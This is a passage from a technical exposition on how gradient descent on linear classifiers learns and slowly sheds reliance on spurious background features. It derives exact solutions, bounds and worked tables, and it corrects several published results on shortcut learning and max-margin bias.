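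In terms of the classifier's output, the ceiling is the same for every B: the spurious part $B w_{\text{sp}}$ can never exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The size of the feature determines how quickly the spurious part gets there. Along the path of gradient flow from zero weights,

$$e^{B^2 w_{\text{inv}}}\left[\,p\,e^{-B w_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{B w_{\text{sp}}}\right] = 2p - 1.$$

Differentiating the left side with respect to time and substituting the two rates of change confirms this, because all the terms cancel. The bracket is the majority's pull on the background weight minus the minority's, and it is zero only at the ceiling. Since the right side is positive, the weight gets ever closer to the ceiling without reaching it.

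As $w_{\text{inv}}$ grows, the bracket shrinks like $e^{-B^2 w_{\text{inv}}}$. For p = 0.9, the ceiling on the spurious part is 1.10. When the invariant weight reaches 4, the spurious part is 0.63 for B = 0.5, 1.07 for B = 1, and indistinguishable from the ceiling for B = 2. With a faint background, such as B = 0.5, the spurious part can stay well below its ceiling for a long time because the growing invariant weight slows its growth before it nears the ceiling.

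For B = 2 and p = 0.9, integrating the equations of gradient flow gives the following path.

| Time t | Invariant part $w_{\text{inv}}$ | Spurious part $B w_{\text{sp}}$ | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1.25 | −0.43 |
| 3.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.10 | 3.06 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 4.11 | 1.10 | 5.21 | 3.01 |

The minority margin is lowest at t = 0.72, when the loss is 1.54 on each minority point and 0.29 on each majority point. The majority still has a larger effect on the background weight because it has nine times as many points. But both groups increase the invariant weight, which from then on grows faster than the spurious part.

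*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of a feature separately from its reliability, on data where both features were noisy. The trained linear models were relatively unbiased by size, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a model rely more on the larger feature. The linear result fits the calculation above, in which B affects the early path but not the ceiling on the output or the final direction. The nonlinear result suggests that the calculation may not carry over to networks.

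### When every minority point is correct

A minority point is correct once $w_{\text{inv}}$ exceeds $B w_{\text{sp}}$. The ceiling bounds the second quantity, so what remains is to show that the first grows fast enough. Under the exponential loss,

$$\frac{dw_{\text{inv}}}{dt} = e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\left[\,p\,e^{-B w_{\text{sp}}} + (1-p)\,e^{B w_{\text{sp}}}\right] \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;e^{-w_{\text{inv}}},$$

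because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Multiplying by $e^{w_{\text{inv}}}$ and integrating from zero gives

$$w_{\text{inv}}(t) \ge \ln\!\left(1 + 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\right).$$

This lower bound reaches the ceiling on the spurious part, $\ln\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, at

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{p/(1-p)} - 1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{2(1-p)} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

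From then on every minority point is correct, whatever B is.

| Majority share p | Background dominates at first if B exceeds | Ceiling on $B w_{\text{sp}}$ | All minority points correct by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.24 | 0.20 | t = 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.10 | t = 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.30 | t = 45 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 3.45 | t = 484 |

The bound is nearly exact when the background is strong. For B = 2 and p = 0.9, the minority points become correct at t = 3.1. This time approaches 3.3 as B grows, because the spurious part rises to its ceiling almost at once and stays there while the invariant part grows. For a small minority, the time is roughly half the reciprocal of the minority's share. At a learning rate of 0.01, the bound corresponds to about 330 steps for p = 0.9 and 4,500 for p = 0.99.

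For a badly misclassified point, the slope of the logistic loss levels off at magnitude 1, whereas that of the exponential loss grows without limit, so the minority points counteract the background weight less under the logistic loss. While the invariant weight is still near zero, the majority and minority gradients on the background weight cancel at $B w_{\text{sp}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, twice the exponential ceiling. This balance point then moves down toward the exponential value as the invariant weight grows. For p = 0.9 and a very strong background, the minority points become correctly classified at about t = 10, compared with 3.3 under the exponential loss.

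Nagarajan and colleagues also state the lower ceiling for the logistic loss (with p and 1 − p interchanged in print), but it is slightly too low for that loss. For B = 1, their solution for the majority margin is $m_+ + e^{m_+} = 1 + 2pt$, and the minority margin has 1 − p in place of p. At p = 0.9 and t = 100, this gives a background weight of 1.14, above the stated ceiling of 1.10. The correction is small and doesn't affect the limit.

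The delay for rare groups also appears in neural networks. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) took CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and cut one class to 1% of its usual size. An 18-layer image network had almost no accuracy on that class, even on its training pictures, for about 60 passes through the data. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, the network needed nearly three times as many further passes to reach 90% on the rare class. The rare group in this experiment is a class rather than a mismatched background, so the result supports the general pattern that networks learn the majority first and the minority later, but it provides little evidence about the formula for t.

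### The errors go, the weight stays

It is tempting to read the recovery of the minority points as the classifier unlearning the background. Under the squared loss that would be right. The squared loss asks for a margin of exactly 1 on every point, and only the weights (1, 0) give both groups that margin. For B = 1 and p = 0.9, gradient flow on half the squared error gives

$$w_{\text{sp}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.2t} - e^{-1.8t}\right),$$

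which peaks at 0.34 near t = 1.4 and is below 0.01 by t = 20. Under the exponential loss the background weight at t = 20 is 1.00 and still rising.

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., 2024) shows the same rise and fall in a larger setting. The paper solves the training dynamics of a linear classifier with squared loss on high-dimensional data from two clouds of points, where the position of the cloud is the spurious feature. In the paper's example, this feature alone classifies 90% of the samples correctly. The classifier first aligns with it almost perfectly, then turns toward the true rule on a time scale about 160 times as long.

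With the exponential loss, the background weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ never comes back down. When the minority points are first classified correctly in the B = 2 example, the training error drops from 10% to zero, and the background weight is at 98% of its ceiling. The spurious ratio is then 1, so the classifier fails on any picture whose misleading background is even slightly stronger than those in the training set. By t = 10 the background weight has risen slightly further, and the ratio has fallen to 0.56 only because the invariant weight has kept growing.

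## How long the spurious feature's share takes to fade

Under the exponential loss, the spurious ratio can fall only because the invariant weight keeps growing. For B = 1, the gradient flow equations have an exact solution that gives the ratio at every moment of training.

### The exact solution

With the exponential loss and B = 1, the two weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_{\text{inv}}}{dt} = p\,e^{-m_+} + (1-p)\,e^{-m_-}, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = p\,e^{-m_+} - (1-p)\,e^{-m_-},$$

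where the majority margin $m_+$ is $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ and the minority margin $m_-$ is $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}$. Adding the two equations gives $dm_+/dt = 2p\,e^{-m_+}$, which no longer involves the minority. Subtracting them gives $dm_-/dt = 2(1-p)\,e^{-m_-}$. The equations separate because the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie at right angles, so a step toward one leaves the margin of the other unchanged.

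It follows that $e^{m_+}$ grows at the constant rate 2p and $e^{m_-}$ at the constant rate 2(1 − p). Starting from zero weights,

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

Nagarajan and colleagues derive this solution in an appendix. Half the difference is the background weight:

$$w_{\text{sp}}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

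For p above one half, the fraction rises steadily from 1 toward p/(1 − p), so the background weight rises throughout training. In the exact solution, only the weight's share of the output goes to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues' slides on the paper instead describe gradient descent as taking exponentially long to bring the weight itself to zero.

That share is the spurious ratio,

$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{inv}}} = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{m_+ + m_-}.$$

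The spurious feature's share is 2p − 1 after the first step and then falls, because the ratio of the minority margin to the majority margin rises steadily toward 1. The table shows this decline for p = 0.9, which the slides illustrate with 45 majority and 5 minority pictures per class.

| Time t | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | $w_{\text{inv}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Spurious ratio | Training loss |
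|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.0097 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | 0.000001 |

The training error is zero in every row after the first. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, while the ratio falls by about half.

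The loss and the ratio are closely linked. The rate of growth of $w_{\text{inv}}$ in the first equation is exactly the average loss, so the invariant weight at any time equals the area under the loss curve so far. The loss is

$$L(t) = \frac{p}{1+2pt} + \frac{1-p}{1+2(1-p)t},$$

which approaches 1/t. The area under 1/t is ln t, so a thousandfold increase in training time adds only 6.9 to the invariant weight.

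For large t the ratio is close to

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\ln t + \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)},$$

and eventually to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ divided by $2 \ln t$. The general theorem of Soudry and colleagues already gives the 1/ln t rate. The exact solution adds the constant in front, which depends on the odds that a training picture belongs to the majority.

### Waiting for a small ratio

Solving the large-t formula for the time at which the ratio reaches a small value r gives

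$$t \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(2r)}.$$

The time grows as a power of the odds, and a smaller target r makes that power higher. The exponent is 5 for r = 0.1 and 50 for r = 0.01.

| Majority share p | Ratio at the start | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.05 | Time to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 4 | 53 | 6.5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 98,000 | 5.8 × 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁴⁷ |
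| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the background takes about 4,000 steps to fade to a tenth of the invariant part for p = 0.6, 98 million for p = 0.9 and 48 trillion for p = 0.99. An ordinary training run is therefore long enough when the correlation is weak, but not when it is strong. Fading to a hundredth takes nearly 10⁵¹ steps for p = 0.9, which is more than 10²¹ times the age of the universe at a trillion steps per second.

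A larger constant learning rate helps only in proportion. At a rate of 1, the ratio for p = 0.9 reaches 0.1 after roughly 98,000 steps, which is feasible, but 0.01 still takes about 10⁴⁸. (Schedules that increase the learning rate as the loss shrinks can do much better.)

Rounding can stop the process long before then. Most deep-learning software stores weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, and near 8 the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. An update smaller than half that gap leaves the weight unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.001 and p = 0.9, updates become this small when the invariant weight reaches about 7.8, after roughly four million steps. The ratio then stays at 0.14 however long training continues.

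People often stop training when the loss is low enough, but classifiers with the same loss can have very different ratios. When the average loss reaches 0.01, the ratio is 0.04 for p = 0.6, 0.26 for p = 0.9 and 0.68 for p = 0.99. All three classifiers also have zero training error, so neither loss nor training error distinguishes them.

### Starting from a classifier that ignores the background

The slow fading might seem to be purely a result of the bad first step. If so, one could avoid it by starting from good weights. The exact solution for other starting points shows that this doesn't work. If the margins start at $m_+(0)$ and $m_-(0)$, then

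$$m_+(t) = \ln\!\big(e^{m_+(0)} + 2pt\big), \qquad m_-(t) = \ln\!\big(e^{m_-(0)} + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

When p = 0.9 and gradient descent starts at $w_{\text{inv}} = 5$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, the classifier already points exactly in the max-margin direction. Its ratio still rises from 0 to 0.06 at t = 100 and peaks at about 0.13 near t = 2,000, then declines at the usual logarithmic rate. Gradient descent first makes the classifier less invariant because both groups start with equal losses per point, so the larger majority group again pulls the background weight up toward its ceiling.

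The large starting weight keeps the peak low because the invariant part is already 5 when the background weight begins to grow. But the background weight tends to the same value from any starting point, $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero only when the training set is balanced (p = 0.5).

### Bounds for richer data

Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result from four points to any task that meets their five conditions. Their theorem makes these further assumptions:

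- The invariant features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and the minority of the training set, which rules out geometric skew.
- The classifier is linear and has no intercept.
- Training is gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero weights.
- The time t is sufficiently large.

Scale the max-margin classifier so that its smallest margin on the training set is 1, and let M be its largest. Let $c = 2(2M-1)/B^2$. Then for every training point,

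$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{M\ln(t+1)}\,\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \;\le\; \frac{B\,w_{\text{sp}}(t)}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln(t+1)}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The symbols Ω and O hide constant factors, which are 1/2 on the left and 1 on the right in the proof. The paper's main text gives a simpler version that omits M and replaces c with 1. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. As p approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit, while the lower one levels off.

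The proof bounds the two parts of the output separately. For the invariant part, it uses Soudry and colleagues' theorem that the weights grow like the max-margin solution times $\ln t$. With a factor of two allowed for the residual, the invariant output at late times lies between $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+t)$ and $2M\ln(1+t)$. The spurious part never exceeds $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and dividing this by the lower bound on the invariant output gives the upper bound on the spurious feature's share.

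The lower bound requires showing that the spurious part gets some distance off the ground. Its weight grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = B\,G(t)\left[\,p\,e^{-Bw_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{Bw_{\text{sp}}}\right],$$

where G(t) is the average of $e^{-w_{\text{inv}} \cdot x_{\text{inv}}}$ over the training points. The proof replaces G by the smallest value it could have, $(1+t)^{-2M}$, and the minority's term in the bracket by the largest value it can reach, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Integrating what remains gives

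$$B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge \ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

These bounds establish the 1/ln t rate and its dependence on p, but they are too loose to predict the ratio accurately. For the four-point example with B = 1 and p = 0.9, M is 1 and c is 2. At t = 1,000 the theorem bounds the ratio between 0.017 and 0.32, and the exact value is 0.17. A separate upper bound for this example, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ divided by $\ln(1+2t)$, is 0.29 at the same t. This bound exceeds the exact ratio by a factor that tends to 2, because the true denominator grows like $2 \ln t$.

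The proof also has a small gap. It integrates from time zero using an estimate of the invariant output that holds only at late times. A different argument avoids the problem and gives a sharper result. Let R be the length of the longest input. The gradient is an average of inputs weighted by their losses, so its length is at most R times the average loss L. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is at most $R^2L^2$, and since the loss starts at 1,

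$$L(t) \ge \frac{1}{1+R^2t}.$$

G(t) is at least as large as the loss, so its integral over all time is infinite. The background weight therefore cannot stall below the ceiling, whatever M and B are. For a training point whose margin under the scaled max-margin classifier is μ, the ratio eventually behaves like

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\mu\ln t}.$$

So the constant c drops out in the long run, and the four-point formula holds for the points nearest the max-margin boundary, where μ = 1. These points are the animals hardest to recognise by shape, and the background has its greatest relative influence on them. For an animal with three times the margin, the background's share is a third as large.

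This conclusion depends on every picture, including the hard ones, having a background of the same strength. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* tests data without that property. In its toy dataset, the hard points carry no spurious feature. The easy points have four times as much of the invariant feature, and they carry the spurious feature with positive and negative signs equally often. There is no correlation to learn, but training starts with a small weight of 0.15 on the spurious feature. After 20,000 steps, more of this weight remained than after training on a control dataset with added hard points that carried the feature. The difference was larger at high learning rates.

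Some spurious weight can remain because the gradient shrinks quickly in the tail of the loss. When the invariant weight is about ln t, the easy points contribute a gradient of about $t^{-4}$. The sum of these contributions over all remaining time is finite, and it can be too small to remove the starting spurious weight. Balancing the groups is therefore not always enough to bring a spurious weight to zero, though its share of the output still fades as the invariant weight grows.

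### The logistic loss, and a simulation

For the logistic loss, the two margin equations given earlier have no such simple solution, but they are easy to solve numerically. For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.76 at t = 1, 0.56 at t = 10, 0.28 at t = 100 and 0.17 at t = 1,000. It starts at 0.80, as with the exponential loss, but falls more slowly at first because the gradient of the logistic loss at margin zero is half as large. By t = 1,000, the two losses give nearly the same ratio.

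Unlike under the exponential loss, the background weight shrinks slightly. It peaks at 1.14 near t = 55 and then falls toward 1.10, and this decline of about 4% is the only unlearning in this example.

Nagarajan and colleagues also state bounds for the logistic loss at large t. Their lower bound on the ratio is the smaller of 1 and

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{3-2p}}{\ln(t+1)}.$$

The upper bound needs a correction. It has $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ in the numerator, which is negative for p above one half, where $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is meant. With the sign corrected, it reads

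$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln(0.5t+1)},$$

and this still fails when p is above about 0.93. At p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000 it gives 0.175, but the two equations give 0.188. The derivation assumes that the invariant weight grows at least as fast as $\ln(0.5t + 1)$, and a very small minority slows it below that. The slip doesn't affect the logarithmic rate, which follows directly from the equations.

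Nagarajan and colleagues simulated this setting for several values of p, drawing 2,048 training points from the four-point distribution with B = 1 and training on the logistic loss at a learning rate of 0.001. They tracked the background weight as a fraction of the length of the weight vector. This fraction nearly equals the spurious ratio when the ratio is small. Even after long training, it seemed to stagnate at a level they describe as proportional to p.

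The exact solution has no such plateau. For p = 0.9 at that learning rate, the ratio is 0.28 after 100,000 steps, 0.17 after a million and 0.13 after ten million. A decline like this looks flat on a linear time axis, which is probably what the simulation shows. The ratio is also not proportional to p. After a million steps it is 0.03 for p = 0.6, 0.17 for p = 0.9 and 0.45 for p = 0.99. From p = 0.6 to p = 0.99, the ratio rises fifteenfold, while p rises by only 65%. The log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ rise elevenfold, which is much closer to the change in the ratio.

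When the correlation is very strong, a finite sample may also contain no minority points. At p = 0.999, the chance of this is about 13% for a sample of 2,048 points. The classifier that gradient descent converges to then uses the background, and no amount of training would remove that reliance.

### What the delay costs at test time

With B = 1, reversing every background at test time causes no errors at any point in training, but it raises the loss. At t = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the average exponential loss is 0.001 on the training distribution and 0.005 when every background is misleading. This factor of 5 equals $1/(2(1-p))$, which is 50 for p = 0.99, and it persists however long training continues. The classifier remains less confident on mismatched pictures by a fixed amount.

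The classifier makes errors only when a misleading background exceeds a threshold of $w_{\text{inv}}/w_{\text{sp}}$, the reciprocal of the spurious ratio. For p = 0.9 under the exponential loss, this threshold is 1.4 times the background's training strength at t = 1, 3.8 times at t = 100, 5.8 times at t = 1,000 and 12 times at t = 1,000,000. Once the background weight levels off, raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the training time needed by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 3 for p = 0.9 and about 10 for p = 0.99.

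Whether this matters depends on the expected shifts. If backgrounds at test time are never more than twice as strong as in training, the classifier for p = 0.9 is safe by t = 10, and the remaining delay does not reduce accuracy. For p = 0.99, tolerance is still only 2.3 at t = 1,000.

A weak invariant feature has the same effect as a strong background. If something partly hides the animal, $x_{\text{inv}}$ is below 1 in size, and a misleading background of ordinary strength makes the prediction wrong once that size falls below the spurious ratio. At t = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the animal's shape must keep at least 17% of its training strength for the prediction to be correct.

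When the shapes vary randomly, the error rate depends on this threshold. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the invariant feature at test time, which breaks the conditions of an easy task. The error rate on pictures with misleading backgrounds is then 3.5% at t = 10, 0.29% at t = 1,000 and 0.11% at t = 1,000,000, compared with a baseline of 0.04% for a classifier that ignores the background. Training from t = 10 to t = 1,000 therefore removes most of the avoidable errors, but after a thousand times more training the error rate is still more than twice the baseline.

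Slow fading does more harm when there are several spurious features. Suppose there are five, which breaks the condition that there be only one, each with B = 1 and p = 0.9 and each independent of the others given the label. The exponential loss again splits into a product, so each feature has its own ceiling of 1.10, and together they can contribute almost 5.5 to the output. At t = 1,000 the invariant weight is only about 4.4, so the classifier mislabels any picture in which all five features point to the wrong label, even though none of them is stronger than in training. Such pictures make up one in 100,000 of the training distribution, and gradient flow gets them right only at about t = 3,000. If the test setting completely reverses all five correlations, every test picture is of this kind, and the classifier at t = 1,000 mislabels them all.

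## When the max-margin classifier itself relies on the spurious feature

In the four-point example, gradient descent approaches a classifier that ignores the background, so training would eventually remove the background's influence. Other training sets have a max-margin classifier that uses the background, even though the animal's shape determines every label. Gradient descent then converges to a classifier that is not invariant, and training longer does not remove the background's influence.

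### A shorter weight vector

In the earlier example with two label-multiplied points, (1, 1) for the majority and (2, −1) for the minority, the max-margin solution is (2/3, 1/3). This solution uses the background because doing so makes the weight vector shorter. With shape alone, the majority point requires the weights (1, 0), whose squared length is 1. The minority point then has a margin of 2, which is more than the required 1.

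The weights (2/3, 1/3) use up that surplus. The majority margin is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the minority margin is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. The squared length of the weights is 5/9, so the distance from the boundary to the nearest point rises from 1 to 1.34.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss can approach the limiting spurious ratio of one half from above or below. If 90% of the pictures belong to the majority group, the ratio starts at 0.73 and falls to 0.54 by t = 1,000,000. If the two groups are equally common, it starts at 0 and rises to 0.43 by the same time. Balancing the groups therefore removes the first step's reliance on the spurious feature, but longer training makes the balanced classifier less invariant.

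If the minority point is at (a, −B) and the majority point at (1, B), with a at least 1, the limiting ratio is the smaller of

$$B^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a-1}{2}.$$

The ratio grows with the gap in difficulty, up to a maximum that depends on the strength of the background. If a is above 3 and B is above 1, the ratio exceeds 1, and the limiting classifier mislabels an ordinary animal ($x_{\text{inv}}$ of size 1) on the wrong background. Neither expression contains the fraction p.

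Such a gap can arise by chance, even if animals on both backgrounds are equally hard on average. Suppose one animal in ten is hard, with $x_{\text{inv}}$ of size 1, and the rest are easy, with size 2. A training set has 990 majority pictures and 10 minority pictures. The majority almost certainly includes hard animals, but the chance that the minority includes none is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If it includes none, the limit is (2/3, 1/3). If it includes even one, the limit is (1, 0).

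### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that something similar happens in real image data. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weight vector that uses only invariant features and gives every training point a margin of at least 1. Let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the shortest one that does this for the minority points alone. They call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. When $w_{\text{min}}$ is much shorter, the max-margin classifier can have a shorter weight vector if it uses the background to classify the majority points and the invariant features to classify the few minority points.

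This argument works only if the required length grows substantially with the number of points. Adding points can never reduce the length, because each one adds a condition, but this doesn't determine how much it grows. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the growth on handwritten digits and photographs, then assumed it without deriving it. They suspect it occurs because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

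A stronger correlation affects the limit by leaving fewer distinct minority pictures in the sample, and fewer pictures need less length to fit. Whether more data would help depends on how the length grows with the number of pictures. If it grew as the square root of that number, a 1% minority would need a tenth of the full length at any sample size. But if some fixed classifier separates all possible pictures with a positive margin, the length has an upper bound, and the skew fades as the number of minority pictures grows.

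### Bounds on the background weight

Write κ for the ratio $\|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$, which is small when the skew is large. For linear classifiers with an intercept, on tasks that meet the five conditions and have B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem says that the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

This is the informal version. In the full version, the lower bound also requires that the background not be too faint and that the minority need less than about half the length the majority needs. The upper bound requires that the minority be no harder to fit than the majority.

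The lower bound comes from constructing a classifier that doubles $w_{\text{min}}$ and adds a background weight of 1/B. Each minority point gets a margin of at least 2 from the invariant features and loses 1 to the background. Each majority point gains 1 from the background, which is enough if the invariant features do not put it on the wrong side. The proof adds that requirement to the definition of $w_{\text{min}}$, which made little difference to its length in the experiments. The constructed classifier has squared length $4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2 + 1/B^2$, and the max-margin classifier cannot be longer.

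Now suppose that the max-margin classifier has a small background weight. The background adds at most $B w_{\text{sp}}$ to any margin, so the invariant part must supply at least $1 - B w_{\text{sp}}$ on every point, which takes a length of at least $(1 - B w_{\text{sp}})\,\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Combining the two facts gives

$$B\,w_{\text{sp}} \;\ge\; 1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa^2 + \frac{1}{4B^2\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}.$$

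The proof gives a stronger bound than the published informal version, which has κ in place of κ². For a strong background, the proof's bound is positive whenever κ is below 1/2, while the informal bound is positive only when κ is below 1/4. At κ = 0.1, the informal bound guarantees a background weight of at least 0.37, and the proof's bound guarantees nearly 0.8.

The upper bound holds because the background lowers every minority margin by $B w_{\text{sp}}$, so the invariant part needs length at least $(1 + B w_{\text{sp}})\,\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ to compensate. The whole classifier is no longer than $w_{\text{all}}$, because $w_{\text{all}}$ already gives every point a sufficient margin. The background weight must therefore be close to zero when κ is close to 1. Overall, the classifier must use the background when the skew is large and cannot use it when there is no skew. The bounds are loose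 in between. In the two-point example, where κ = 1/2, the upper bound is 1 and the true weight is 1/3.

When $B w_{\text{sp}}$ is near 1, reversing the background flips the prediction for the points closest to the boundary. Their margin is 1, and the reversal lowers it by $2B w_{\text{sp}}$, which is nearly 2.

### The handwritten digits

The experiment described earlier, which separates digits 0–4 from 5–9, tests this prediction on a max-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues multiplied the pixels of each image by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, which gave 50,000 features. They used at most 6,400 images, so the features could easily separate the classes. The added background coordinate was +100 or −100, about a tenth of the feature vector's norm in magnitude.

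Besides the fall in accuracy under stronger training correlations, they found that the length of the max-margin vector on the same kind of features grew with the number of images, as the explanation requires. Both patterns also appeared on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. (They did not group the ten classes into two sets of five, because random features classified that version poorly even without a shift.)

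This experiment uses the max-margin classifier, so slow convergence cannot explain the errors. The evidence that geometric skew causes them is less direct, because raising the correlation changes both the size of the minority and the skew. The theorem provides the missing evidence for linear classifiers, but it does not explain why the length grows.

### Memorising the minority with noise

A dataset from Puli and colleagues suggests one reason for the growth. As in the four-point example, the invariant feature equals the label, and a background of size B agrees with the label with probability p. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, which carries no information about the label but which a classifier can use to memorise individual pictures.

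Noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Adding up the noise vectors of a few pictures, each multiplied by its label, therefore gives weights that raise the margins of those pictures a lot and barely affect the others. Memorising more pictures takes a longer weight vector. With m pictures and d noise dimensions, where d is much larger than m, the shortest vector that fits the pictures without using the background has a squared length of roughly $m/(m+d)$. For 10,000 noise dimensions, its length is about 0.10 for 100 pictures and 0.30 for 1,000. So in this dataset we can derive the growth that Nagarajan and colleagues observed. The length levels off at 1, because a vector of that length can fit any number of pictures using the invariant feature alone.

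Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier can rely more on the background than on the invariant feature. For a training set of n pictures, k of them in the minority, their theorem requires constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that:

- n is greater than $N_0$, and k is at least 1 but less than n/10;
- the dimension d is at least $C_1 k \ln(3n)$;
- the background size B is greater than $C_2\sqrt{d/k}$.

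Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set, $B w_{\text{sp}} > w_{\text{inv}}$, so the spurious ratio is above 1.

The proof compares the squared lengths of two kinds of classifier. The first kind ignores the invariant feature, separates the majority by background and memorises the minority. Its noise weights are about 2/d times the sum of the minority's label-multiplied noise vectors. These weights add about 2 to each minority margin, which offsets the 1 that the background subtracts and leaves a margin of 1. Their squared length is about 4k/d. The background weight is about 1/B, and the condition on B keeps its square below roughly 2k/d, so the total is below about 6k/d. The second kind relies at least as much on the invariant feature as on the background. Its squared length is at least about 6.7k/d, so the max-margin classifier cannot be of this kind.

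Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, 100 of them in the minority, with B = 10 and 10,000 noise dimensions. If we treat the noise vectors of different pictures as exactly perpendicular, the optimality conditions give the following approximate margins for the max-margin classifier.

| Picture | From the invariant feature | From the background | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, majority | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1 |
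| Training, minority | 0.04 | −0.70 | 1.66 | 1 |
| New, majority | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0 on average | 0.74 on average |
| New, minority | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0 on average | −0.66 on average |

The squared length of this weight vector is about 0.04, compared with 1 for the invariant feature alone. On new pictures, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the classifier gets almost every new minority picture wrong. Training accuracy is perfect, and every group has the same smallest margin, so the problem is not visible in the training set.

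The proof's constants are far more conservative than this. $C_1$ is about 5.6 million, so even one minority picture among 1,000 would require some 45 million dimensions. Puli and colleagues also derive a version with fewer dimensions than training pictures, so the effect does not require *overparameterization*, meaning more weights than examples. The minority must be very small, however. If d is a fraction τ of n, the minority's share must be below $\tau/(C_1 \ln(3n))$, a limit that shrinks as the dataset grows.

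### An experiment with 300 dimensions

Puli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 pictures, with d = 300 and B = 10. The background agrees with the label in 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs (passes through the training set). It correctly classified about 90% of the test pictures whose background agreed with the label and about 30% of the rest. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the bias toward large margins.

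That explanation probably does not hold for this experiment, because the true max-margin classifier would do better. Every input multiplied by its label has an invariant coordinate of 1, so the optimality conditions imply that $w_{\text{inv}}$ equals the squared length of the whole weight vector. The other weights together therefore have squared length $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{inv}}^2$, which is at most 1/4.

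Next, average the margins of the k minority pictures. The average of their label-multiplied noise vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 1.73 for 100 minority pictures. Since the noise weights have length at most 1/2, noise can contribute at most about 0.86 to the average minority margin. That margin must be at least 1, so

$$w_{\text{inv}} - B\,w_{\text{sp}} \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d/k} \;\approx\; 0.14.$$

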